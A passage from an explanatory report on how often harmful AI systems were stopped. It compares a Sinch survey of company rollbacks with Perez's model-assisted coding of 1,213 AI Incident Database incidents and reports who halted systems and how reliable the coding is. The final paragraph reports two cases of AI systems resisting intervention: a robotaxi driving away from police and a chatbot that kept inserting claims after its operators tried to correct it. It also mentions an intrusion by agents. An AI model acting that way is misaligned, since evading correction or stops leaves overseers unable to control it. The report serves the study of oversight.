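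Sinch suggests that companies without any rollbacks may be the ones with the least visibility into their AI agents. Some probably are, but others may have had fewer faults or used agents for safer work. Confidence did not rule out rollbacks, since 75% of survey respondents who were at least somewhat confident in their company's readiness had already had one. But 90% of all respondents were that confident, so this figure could hardly have differed much from the rate for all respondents.

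### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Incident records show what happened when AI systems caused harm, without relying on companies' opinions of themselves. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. Of its 1,480 incidents, Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and excluded another 187 because AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

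The two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents without access to each other's answers. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system, whether a stop would have been possible, and what was missing if there was no stop. Perez settled disagreements using rules set before the full set of results was resolved, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm.

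Perez's figure of about 80% without a stop includes cases in which a company withdrew the system later, because a stop counts only if it interrupted the system during the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

In the 241 incidents where an AI system was stopped, an institution usually made the decision. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. A technical control inside the system stopped it in only 32.

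The 80% is compatible with Sinch's 74% because Sinch counts companies and Perez counts incidents. If a company had ten harmful incidents and withdrew its agent once, Sinch would count the company as a "yes", while Perez could count nine of the ten incidents as unstopped. Sinch would also include a withdrawal made after the harm was complete, but Perez does not.

The database probably makes stopping look rarer than it is. If the invoice company halts its agent after two wrong payments and recovers the money, newspapers are unlikely to report it. The database also contains many deepfakes and false statements, which have little in common with a company's payment agent.

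The models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, compared with 60% for whether a stop was available. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and corrected five, so the models were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. The finding that most incidents had no stop is fairly secure, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise that share to about 86%. The findings about missing technology or authority are much less certain.

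Only 120 incidents involved agentic systems, which Perez defines broadly to include self-driving cars and patrol robots. About 32% of these had a stop, compared with 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools. In 35 agentic incidents, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of those the technical means were missing. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to show what companies' software agents usually lack.

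Perez's figures also imply that another 47 agentic incidents had a stop available that nobody used, more than the 35 that had no stop. The classification is uncertain, but it gives companies a reason to run drills that test whether people notice a problem and decide to stop the system. A drill that begins when someone presses the button would miss such failures.

The AI system resisted human intervention in two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting claims about South African politics into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither case involved an agent doing office work. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few companies used autonomous agents, and the May 2026 version of the database predates the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Such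 resistance was rare in public reports up to May 2026, but the count does not give a reliable rate for the agents companies use now.
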